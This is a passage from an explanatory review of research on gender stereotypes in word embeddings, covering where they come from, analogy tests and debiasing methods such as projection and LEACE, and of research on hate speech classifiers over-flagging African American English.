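The researchers checked the estimates by deleting groups of articles and retraining the embeddings. They used groups because training involves chance, so two embeddings trained on identical text differ slightly, and these differences hide the effect of a single article. They deleted groups of 100 to 10,000 articles that they expected to have the largest effects, and trained five new embeddings each time. They did the same with smaller groups from Simple English Wikipedia, and ran a second test on musical instruments and weapons. In all four combinations of text and test, the predicted scores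 closely matched the measured ones (*r*² of at least 0.985, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). However, the method underestimated the change when a deletion reversed the association.

In embeddings trained on the New York Times, the effect size for the gender associations of science and the arts was 1.14 with GloVe and 1.35 with word2vec. Deleting the 10,000 articles that had raised the GloVe score most, or 0.7% of the archive, lowered the word2vec score to 0.11. Performance on analogy questions did not change significantly. Deleting random groups of articles changed a score significantly in only 2 of 36 cases, compared with 38 of 40 for deliberately chosen groups.

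The other 99% of the archive may still contain the association. The score is the balance between articles that raise it and articles that lower it, so deleting those with the strongest effect in one direction can bring it to zero while thousands with a weaker effect in the same direction remain.

#### What the articles were about

Brunet and colleagues read the 50 most influential articles. Those that strengthened the link between men and science were mostly about male scientists and engineers, and several were obituaries. "Kaj Aage Strand, 93, Astronomer At the U.S. Naval Observatory" was at the top of the list. Another, "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", listed award winners who were almost all men.

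The articles that weakened the link included interviews with female doctors and scientists, and a report on pay and recognition called "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". But "Hormone Therapy Study Finds Risk for Some" had the largest effect, and three more of the top 25 were about oestrogen. These articles presumably put words for women close to words for research because women were the patients, and GloVe counts neighbouring words without distinguishing patients from scientists.

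A few articles had the opposite effect from what their content suggests. For example, a guide to events on Long Island strengthened the link between men and science, even though it mentioned that a group for women in science would host an astronomy evening.

Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, but they did contain related words and some of the test's male or female words. An article that repeatedly puts "he" near "telescope" changes the vector for "he". If "telescope" also appears near "astronomy" elsewhere in the archive, the vectors for "he" and "astronomy" become more similar, even though the article never mentions astronomy. A search for only sentences with both "he" and "astronomy" would miss this effect. On Simple English Wikipedia, Brunet and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that counts how often words appear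 together. Deleting the ten articles their method picked reduced the score by 40%, compared with 4% for the ten picked by the simpler method.

#### Rare words in the test

Many of the influential articles were about astronomy because "astronomy" was the rarest of the eight science words. "Hers" was the rarest of the eight female words. WEAT gives each word in a set the same weight, however often it appears. Few counts constrain a rare word's vector (its curvature in the formula above is low), so a handful of articles can move it a long way. Brunet and colleagues found that the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in how far the deletions shifted it relative to the other test words.

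As a result, deleting just 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the archive, reversed the GloVe score, making the arts appear more male than science. This reversal reflects the test as much as the newspaper. The word2vec score also fell, and the science and arts words moved as expected along a gender direction like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used, which suggests that the effect is not limited to GloVe or WEAT. Both checks used the same word lists, however, so they do not show whether "nurse" or "engineer" would have moved too.

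### When the association forms

How often a word appears in the training text also affects how early in training it acquires a gender association. In *The Birth of Bias*, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, passing through the text 40 times and saving copies of the model along the way. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads words in order, and its first layer is a word embedding.

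The researchers divided training into three phases. During roughly the first third of the first pass through the data, the model had no stable representation of gender, and the best predictor of an occupation's gender lean was how often the word appeared. In the second phase, the model gradually gathered most of its information about gender into one of the numbers in each word's vector. In the third, which began after about three passes, it strengthened this pattern. By the end, that number alone could separate male from female words, such as "son" and "daughter", with about 90% accuracy.

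"Nurse", which appeared 783 times in the text, leaned towards women earlier than "receptionist", which appeared 66 times, although both leaned strongly by the end. Van der Wal and colleagues thought the likely reasons were that "nurse" appeared more often and had a stronger connection with female words in the text.

During the second phase, the correlation between the occupations' gender lean and US labour statistics rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. The model had no access to those statistics, so the information must have come from the text. However, counts of male and female words near each occupation had a correlation of only 0.33 with them, and the researchers could not say what else in the text the model had used.

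Male and female words developed differently. The single number mainly marked words as female, while information about male words was spread over the rest of the vector. When the researchers removed the main gender direction once, occupations such as "nurse" became less female in the embedding, but occupations such as "mechanic" became slightly more male.

### Do the associations match real employment?

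One interpretation is that embeddings describe the world fairly accurately. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender association of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. They called such associations "veridical", meaning factually accurate.

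Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, found a similar pattern in the Google News vectors. Women's share of an occupation accounted for 46% of the variation in its gender association, and occupations with about equal numbers of men and women had almost no association on average. In embeddings trained on American books and other texts from each decade of the twentieth century, the relation between an occupation's gender association and women's share of its jobs was much the same in every decade from 1910 to 1990. As women entered more occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average association moved towards neutral.

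The strength of the match varies greatly with the method. A correlation of 0.90 means that employment accounts for 81% of the variation, compared with 46% in Google News. Sutton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom, or about a third of the variation. "Secretary" was among the ten or so occupations their embeddings most associated with men, perhaps because news agencies often write about secretaries of state and of defence.

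Garg and colleagues then tested whether the embedding follows employment or people's ideas about employment, using occupation stereotype ratings collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The ratings alone accounted for 66% of the variation in the Google News associations, and real employment alone for 41%. When a single regression included both, the ratings still predicted the associations, but employment was no longer a significant predictor.

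When raters thought an occupation was more female than its actual workforce, the embedding's gender association was usually skewed in the same direction (a correlation of 0.65). Ratings and employment are so closely correlated that a regression cannot separate their effects cleanly, and the raters may not have been typical Americans. Still, this is good evidence that the text reflects stereotypes as well as, roughly, who does which job.

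### What writers leave out

The other reading starts from the fact that people do not write to record how common things are. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme questioned the assumption that events and properties appear in text about as often as in life. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) defines reporting bias as people's habit of leaving obvious facts unstated. For example, writers seldom mention a banana's color when it is yellow, but they do when it is blue. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) similarly notes that text underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones.

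For occupations, this would mean that writers specify gender when it is unexpected, which would explain why "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse".

Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested the idea on 37 occupations in 119 billion words from the discussion site Reddit and 3 billion from Wikipedia. If writers mainly mark the unexpected, they should mention gender more for occupations that one sex dominates. There was almost no such pattern, with correlations of 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia. (This is a blunt test, because an occupation with very few men also gives writers few men to remark on.)

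On Reddit, people instead mentioned gender more often the more women an occupation had, with a correlation of about 0.5. This was true of both "female" and "male". Many of the comments about nurses that specified gender were derogatory or sexually explicit. The pattern was very weak on Wikipedia. So "male nurse" may be common mainly because people mention gender when they write about jobs they associate with women, and less because men are rare in nursing.

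Reporting bias also matters less for pronouns than for adjectives. A writer can leave out "female" before "nurse" but tends to use "she" or "he" in the next sentence, whether or not the nurse's gender is surprising. Pronouns are very common, so they probably contribute far more to a word's vector than phrases like "male nurse". This would explain how embeddings can match employment figures fairly well despite reporting bias.

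Newer language models overcome only part of the distortion. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), found that models had become better at estimating the plausibility of common but rarely mentioned things, but overestimated the plausibility of very rare ones. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), tested much larger models on the typical colours of objects and concluded that size alone can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

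### Unrepresentative of whom?

The New York Times archive represents the newspaper's own output very well but American scientists much less well, because newspapers write about people who win prizes, run institutions or die famous. An astronomer who died at 93 probably started work when few women could enter the profession, so an obituary adds that older gender imbalance to a recent year's text. Collecting more issues of the same newspaper would not change this. A sample that matched the workforce would need fewer articles about prominent people and more about everyone else, and it would still show more male than female engineers.

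The sociologist Wenhao Jiang traced the gender associations of occupations through 127 billion words of American English from 1900 to 2019. Many women have entered high-income professional and managerial jobs in recent years, but the words for these jobs have mostly not become more associated with women, according to the American Sociological Association's *Words Matter When It Comes to Wages, Prestige Linked to Female-Associated Jobs*. One suggested reason is that the most visible people in these jobs, such as chief executives and board members, are still mainly men.

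#### A stereotype without a matching fact

Age provides a clearer test than occupation, because the US census shows no systematic age difference between working men and women. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women appeared younger than men in every collection, including those from Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. In production and service industries, women were older than men in the census but appeared younger in Google's images.

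Some of these collections may accurately record an unusual group. Actresses and other female celebrities on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than the men, according to their real ages, so the pictures misrepresent women in general even though they are accurate. The comparison with the census is also fairly coarse. Guilbeault and colleagues had to compare whole industries because no figures combined age and sex for each occupation.

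Text also associates men with older age and women with youth. Researchers used GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model trained on web pages, to place 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. The correlation between the scales was 0.87, and eight other models showed a similar pattern. Seniority may account for part of the correlation, since titles such as "chairman" suggest someone who is both older and male.

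In June 2024, they also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names of similar popularity and perceived age. For the same occupations, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model then scored the résumés, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. The researchers did not trace these differences to particular training texts, and OpenAI had also trained the model on people's judgements of its answers.

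## Do the famous analogy and the proposed correction hold up?

The analogy "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because the software that produced it could not have returned "computer programmer" as the answer. The correction that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed works as mathematically defined, but it leaves much of the gender pattern among neutral words in place. Evidence from occupations and association tests, which does not depend on the analogy, shows that Google's embedding does contain gender stereotypes.

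### An answer the software could not give

Standard analogy software has a rule against returning any of the three words in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed the rule and repeated some well-known queries on the Google News vectors:

| Query | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |
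| Man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |

The step from "man" to "woman" is usually so small that the starting word remains the closest match. Harmless analogies depend on the rule too. Without it, a program may complete "man is to king as woman is to …" with "king", and accuracy on Mikolov and colleagues' analogy test falls from 74% to 21%. Bolukbasi and colleagues mentioned the rule in an appendix, but Nissim and colleagues thought many people who repeated the analogy did not know about it.

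"Homemaker" is therefore only the best answer among the words the program could return. It could rank first even if "computer programmer" were almost as close to "woman" as to "man".

The title analogy came from ordinary vector arithmetic. The paper's analogy generator could not have produced it, because it searched only the 50,000 most frequent entries and "computer programmer" is number 57,255. With a larger vocabulary, the generator's formula matched "computer programmer" with "schoolteacher". The generator also cannot pair a word with itself, because the difference between a vector and itself is zero and therefore scores zero. Raters called 19% of the generator's pairs stereotypes, but every pair they judged had to contain two different words.

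### Choosing the question and the answer

Researchers usually ask "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" and seldom swap "man" and "woman", though doing so can give a different kind of answer. They also rarely state what an unbiased answer would be. If the unbiased answer is "doctor", a program that cannot return its input words will always fail the test.

The intended relation can also be unclear. The ten closest answers for "woman" include "obstetrician" and "midwife", perhaps because these professions have female patients rather than because women work in them. Replacing "woman" with "dog" gives "veterinarian".

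Technical settings matter too. Nissim and colleagues used the generator's formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …" with different vocabulary sizes and different limits on the distance between the paired words:

| Vocabulary | Limit 0.8 | Limit 1.0 | Limit 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 words | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 words | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
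| All 3 million | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no reason for using 50,000 words, and chose a limit of 1.0 because it often worked well in practice.

A 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues, on racial and religious bias in vectors trained on Reddit, shows how selective reporting can mislead. They meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to …", but by mistake they asked "caucasian is to criminal as black is to …". They looked down the list of answers, found "police", and reported that black is to criminal as caucasian is to police, which is the opposite of the analogy their vectors had produced.

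Manzini and colleagues corrected the mistake in a second version with six new examples. In five of these, an input word ranked above the answer they reported. Nissim and colleagues could not reasonably reproduce four of the six examples in the third version. One reported answer, "warzone", ranked 7,172nd on average. Searching that far down a list will probably turn up an offensive answer to almost any question. Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the tenth answer also report the nine above it.

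They still held that "embeddings *do* encode human biases" and cited the association tests and employment comparisons by Caliskan, Garg and their colleagues.

### What remains after the correction

Hard correction removes the gender direction from every word that should be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether a program could still identify which of these words had leaned towards men or women before the correction. They used the corrected vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues published and left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen".

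First they took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women before the correction and the 500 that had leaned most towards men. A standard clustering program sorted the 1,000 corrected vectors into two groups without any information about gender. The groups matched the words' original leaning with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the uncorrected vectors. Guessing would give about 50%.

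Next they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. It identified the original leaning of 98.3% of them before the correction and 88.9% after. They also counted how many of an occupation's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. The correction reduced the correlation between this count and the occupation's own original leaning only from 0.747 to 0.606.

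#### Why neighbours stay together

Removing one direction changes most similarities very little. Suppose that two words have vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.50 and a component of 0.2 each along the gender direction. Gender then contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their similarity. After the program subtracts the gender components and rescales the vectors, the similarity is

(0.50 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.48

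After the correction, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which were also closer to "she" before the correction.

The same gender components matter much more when two words have little else in common. If their similarity is 0.06, removing 0.04 takes away about two-thirds of it. This could explain why Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender, even though the large groups that Gonen and Goldberg examined barely changed.

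Bolukbasi and colleagues had recognised such associations and called them indirect bias. Gonen and Goldberg acknowledged this but objected that the earlier paper had neither measured how widespread the associations were nor offered a way to remove them.

#### Are the remaining groups a form of bias?

Some of the remaining similarity is legitimate. Before the correction, the words most associated with women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those most associated with men included "rookie" and "training camp". A program could separate many of these words by subject alone.

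Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to reduce gender associations among neutral words while keeping meaningful associations within subjects such as fashion and football. These aims conflict when a subject is itself gender-stereotyped. The 92.5% figure therefore shows that a program can recover the words' original gender leaning, but not how much of the grouping should be removed.

Recoverable information can still do harm. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of software that learns to rate résumés from biased past decisions. It could learn to favour some male-leaning words and then extend the preference to similar words, without access to applicants' gender.

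### When removing a direction is enough

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, removing gender directions from finished word vectors is equivalent to training on unbiased text. The proof covers methods such as GloVe and skip-gram, whose vectors approximately reproduce a table of how strongly words are associated in the text. The entry for "nurse" and "she" is approximately the dot product nurse · she*, where she* is a second vector that represents "she" as a neighbouring word.

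"Nurse" is unbiased with respect to "she" and "he" if its two entries are equal, which means that

nurse · (she* − he*) = 0

Suppose that each neighbour vector is the ordinary word vector multiplied by the same constant λ. Then

nurse · (she* − he*) = λ × nurse · (she − he)

Subtracting the part of "nurse" along she − he makes the right-hand side zero, so the two entries become equal, as they would be if the text had associated "nurse" equally with "she" and "he".

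The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the table exactly, which real vectors do not. It also assumes that the vectors keep their original lengths and that the program removes every direction in which the chosen pairs differ. Hard correction instead rescales the vectors and removes only one direction.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the chosen word pairs. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with one of "policeman" and "policewoman" than with the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still group words by gender.

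The choice of words to correct can matter as much as the method. The extended list of gendered words that Bolukbasi and colleagues exempted from correction included "wolf cub" but not "godfather". In a test on word vectors trained on Wikipedia, correction with this list kept 80.0% of strongly gendered stereotyped analogies and only 16.5% of appropriate ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead corrected only words that lay further along a stereotype direction, built from pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife", than along the ordinary gender direction. This rule kept 36.7% of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones.

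### Removing more than one direction

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a program find the directions to remove. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, which predicts gender from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier used.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does better than guessing.

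They applied 35 rounds to GloVe vectors, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, while removing the ten directions given by Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%. Much of the gender information therefore lay in directions that the hand-picked pairs had missed.

The words no longer formed male and female clusters, but a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complex ways, could still tell which way each word had leaned with 85.0% accuracy. The correlation between an occupation's original leaning and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this measure can overstate the remaining bias. For example, "chemist" may count as male only because it is close to other scientific occupations that used to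 lean male.

Repeated rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection, while disturbing the other relations between words less.

#### A guarantee against linear classifiers

*LEACE* (2023) shows that linear classifiers can predict a vector's group no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so if women and men have the same average vector, every linear classifier gives them the same average score.

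The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

new *x* = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − average *x*)

*W* rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* picks out the part along which the group averages differ, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original vector.

The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one number in the vector is −1 for half of the women, 1 for the other half and 0 for all the men. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from this number, but a classifier that squares it can tell the groups apart perfectly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that uses neural networks to find what to remove. However, *LEACE* suggests that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful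 information is probably impractical unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

Another approach is to retrain the embedding and penalise it whenever a second model can predict a word's gender leaning. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, found that clusters then matched the original leaning with 66% accuracy, compared with 88.9% after ordinary projection. But the only training text was Kafka's novella *Metamorphosis*, which supplied just 1,312 words, so the result may not hold for a normal embedding.

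### Do corrected vectors lead to fairer decisions?

Researchers have tested both methods on software that predicts people's occupations from short online biographies. One measure of unfairness is the gap between women and men in how often the software correctly identifies, for example, surgeons. The vectors came from BERT, an early language model that gives a whole biography a vector based on its context.

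Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the average gap across 28 occupations from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. In the *LEACE* experiment, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers retrained the occupation classifier on the corrected vectors, however, the gap rose to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from these vectors overall.

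This can happen because equal averages for all women and all men do not imply equal averages within each occupation. Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and that women are 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons. One number in the vector is two points higher for nurses than for surgeons of the same sex. If women and men in the same occupation had the same average, women's overall average would be 1.2 points higher than men's, because a larger share of women are nurses. To make the overall averages equal, the correction has to put women 1.2 points below men within each occupation. A classifier applied only to nurses can then use this difference to tell women from men.

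He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. If gender and occupation are associated, no correction can hide gender from linear classifiers both overall and within each occupation unless it also removes all linear information about occupation. Their proof covers any two associated yes-or-no attributes, so it also applies to vectors inside language models.

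They applied least-squares concept erasure to vectors from four image models and tested 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. In all four models, a classifier could still detect the supposedly erased attribute among photographs that shared the same value of the other attribute. The stronger the association between the two attributes, the more the results within these groups differed from the overall result. A developer can instead remove the differences within each group, but the groups still reveal something about the attribute. For example, a nurse is more likely than other people to be a woman.

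### Do embedding scores predict unfairness?

A score for an embedding is useful to developers only if it helps predict how software built on the embedding will treat people. The standard scores can also change with the choice of test words. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT, which compares associations between sets of words, always gives an effect size of 2 or −2 when each set contains one word, however small the difference in association. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" when they used "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they used "woman" and "man". Tests usually have several words in each set, which makes them harder to manipulate in this way.

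Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, examined direct bias, the average overlap between neutral words and the gender direction. Direct bias fell towards zero as the researchers used more numbers to represent each word, and it often varied more with this setting than with the training text. This is partly because two random directions overlap less when each word has more numbers. Their average overlap is about 0.11 with 50 numbers per word, more than twice the figure for the 300 numbers in Google's embedding. Direct bias therefore cannot be compared between embeddings of different sizes. The ranking of occupations within an embedding was more stable, at least with 128 numbers or more per word.

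With a better measure, researchers can test whether training strengthens an association, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had warned about but not measured. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared gender associations in Wikipedia's text with those in skip-gram vectors trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength hardly changed (0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors), but for 68 stereotyped words it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. The rise is evidence that training amplified the bias, although the figures for the text depend on constants that the researchers had to estimate.

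Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the link between bias in embeddings and bias in applications. They made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart. They then used the embeddings in hundreds of models for two tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish.

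WEAT scores had a moderately high correlation with unfairness in a few set-ups, but no correlation or a negative one in most. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to test the finished application for bias rather than rely on embedding scores.

Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, noted that the earlier study had compared scores for words about mathematics and the arts with errors about occupations. They repeated the comparison with words from each application's test data. The scores then predicted bias in the pronoun task but still not in hate speech detection. Hate speech detection may differ because the classifier also learns from annotators' judgements of whole posts, which can introduce bias that the word vectors do not contain.

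## Why do hate speech classifiers flag African American English more often?

Hate speech classifiers flag African American English (AAE) more often largely because annotators flagged it more often in the training data. Annotators who see only the text of a post often mark harmless AAE as offensive. Developers make this worse when they collect posts by searching for slurs and swear words, because annotators will call most of the AAE posts found this way offensive. The evidence for both causes is good, but nobody knows how much of the gap in flagging rates is error, because there is no agreed set of correct labels.

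African American English uses some words differently from other varieties of English. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective, a widely used moderation program from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

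### The gap in labels and classifiers

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. The keyword dataset has 24,783 tweets found by searching for terms from HateBase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. The mixed dataset has 99,996 tweets and combines a large random sample with negative tweets that contain such terms. Crowdworkers labelled both.

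Neither dataset recorded the writers' dialect, so the researchers estimated it with a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016. The model learned from census figures on race and 60 million tweets with known locations. It gives each tweet one probability of being in AAE and another of being in "white-aligned" English, the kind typical of mostly white areas.

The probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in the keyword dataset (0.42) and with "abusive" in the mixed dataset (0.35). Its correlations with hate speech were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14, respectively), so the problem mainly concerns the milder labels.

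Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and counted its false alarms, the tweets that it classified as offensive or abusive but the annotators did not.

| Training data | False alarms, AAE | False alarms, white-aligned | Accuracy, AAE | Accuracy, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword dataset | 46.3% | 9.0% | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Mixed dataset | 26.0% | 4.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

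The network trained on the keyword dataset had a false alarm rate five times as high for AAE, yet its accuracy was also higher for AAE. Annotators had given nearly all the AAE tweets in that dataset a toxic label, so a classifier that flagged them usually agreed with the annotators. Because so few AAE tweets lacked a toxic label, the 46.3% figure is probably based on a small sample. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) reports only 49 such tweets in the test portion of the dataset.

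In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar pattern with a simpler type of classifier, training one on each of five datasets. They ran each classifier on tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE ("black-aligned" tweets) and by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English.

| Who labelled the training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
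|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowdworkers (keyword dataset) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| A research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowdworkers (mixed dataset) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The classifiers flagged black-aligned tweets significantly more often in nine of eleven comparisons. Both exceptions were for the label "racism", which the classifiers hardly ever assigned. Most of the racist examples in their training data were anti-Muslim.

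### How mislabelled posts produce a biased filter

Suppose that 10% of posts in every dialect are truly offensive. Annotators recognise all of these, but they also mark 20% of harmless AAE posts as offensive, compared with 5% of harmless posts in other dialects. The share of posts with the label "offensive" is then

AAE: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%

Other dialects: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

A filter that learns these labels perfectly will flag AAE posts almost twice as often as other posts, although AAE speakers are no more offensive than anyone else. Eighteen of every 28 AAE posts it flags are harmless.

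The test labels contain the same mistakes, so they favour a filter that copies the annotators over one that makes no mistakes:

| Filter | Dialect | Score on the test labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators | AAE | 100% | 82% |
| Copies the annotators | Other | 100% | 95.5% |
| Makes no mistakes | AAE | 82% | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | Other | 95.5% | 100% |

A developer who trusts the test will choose the biased filter and conclude that the flawless one works badly on African American English.

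A classifier can closely copy labelling mistakes only if something in the text predicts them, and real labels depend heavily on particular words. In the mixed dataset, the strongest predictors of "hateful" were the singular and plural of the n-word spelled with a final "-a", a form that many Black Americans use among themselves without hostility. Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset, and it labelled 91% of black-aligned tweets containing the word as hate speech.

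### What happened when annotators knew the dialect

The arithmetic assumes that annotators misjudge harmless AAE. Sap and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of workers saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Five workers in each group rated each tweet. For AAE tweets, the shares of "yes" answers were:

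| Information given | Workers | "Could offend someone" | "Offends me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The experiment is the best evidence that part of the gap comes from annotators and not from the tweets, because the tweets were the same in all three groups.

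Missing information may not have been the only cause. Workers in the second and third groups were also told that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and were given two examples from AAE. Some may simply have followed this advice. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three-quarters of the workers were white.

The wording of the question affected workers' answers even more than the added information did. Workers who saw only the text answered that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time, but that it offended them personally only 26.9% of the time. A dataset's share of "offensive" posts therefore depends partly on the question its creators asked, as well as on the annotators' own beliefs and whether the majority's answer becomes the label.

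### What keyword searches add

Hateful posts are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. Researchers therefore often search for posts with words that may signal hate speech, but some of these words are far more common in AAE than in other varieties of English.

Davidson and colleagues' collection had 1.1 million black-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. The n-word with a final "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. Searching for that word would return roughly 24,750 black-aligned and 21,750 white-aligned tweets, raising the black-aligned share from 7% to 53%.

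More examples from a minority group usually help a model, but not when nearly all of them are labeled toxic. In the test portion of the keyword dataset, 97% of the AAE tweets had a toxic label, compared with 71% in the mixed dataset. The keyword dataset contains almost no AAE about everyday topics like homework or the weather, so a classifier trained on it can treat ordinary features of the dialect as signs of abuse. This would explain why the classifiers wrongly flagged even AAE tweets that the annotators had labeled non-toxic. Label bias alone would not explain those errors, because it would only make a classifier repeat the annotators' mistakes.

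Keyword searches distort samples in other ways too. The HateBase lexicon includes "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", which are nearly always harmless. The dataset that two researchers labelled for racism and sexism began with a search for seventeen terms. One user wrote 99% of its racist tweets, and two users wrote 70% of its sexist ones.

### Could something else explain the gap?

The AAE tweets in these datasets may contain more swearing. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted 75,023 tweets from the mixed dataset into 30 topics by vocabulary. Two topics were strongly linked to the labels "abusive" and "hateful". Only one of these was also strongly linked to AAE, and it consisted mainly of swear words and the reclaimed n-word. Much of the gap in the labels is therefore tied to a fairly small set of words.

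This finding does not show whether the labels are wrong. Many of the tweets in that topic were casual remarks or complaints, and Davidson and Bhattacharya doubted that the examples they quoted were meant to be abusive. The other topic, which contained personal attacks and references to pornography, was slightly less common in tweets likely to be AAE.

For a fairer comparison, Davidson and colleagues looked only at tweets that contained the same word, either the reclaimed n-word or "bitch". Most of the differences shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, the classifier trained on the keyword dataset labelled 57.8% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of white-aligned ones, but it labelled more of the black-aligned tweets offensive (41.8% against 34.7%). Among tweets with "bitch", the classifier trained on the mixed dataset labelled 7.4% of black-aligned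 tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones. Differences in the use of single words thus explain only part of the gap, and other words in the tweets may explain some of the rest.

#### Errors in the dialect model

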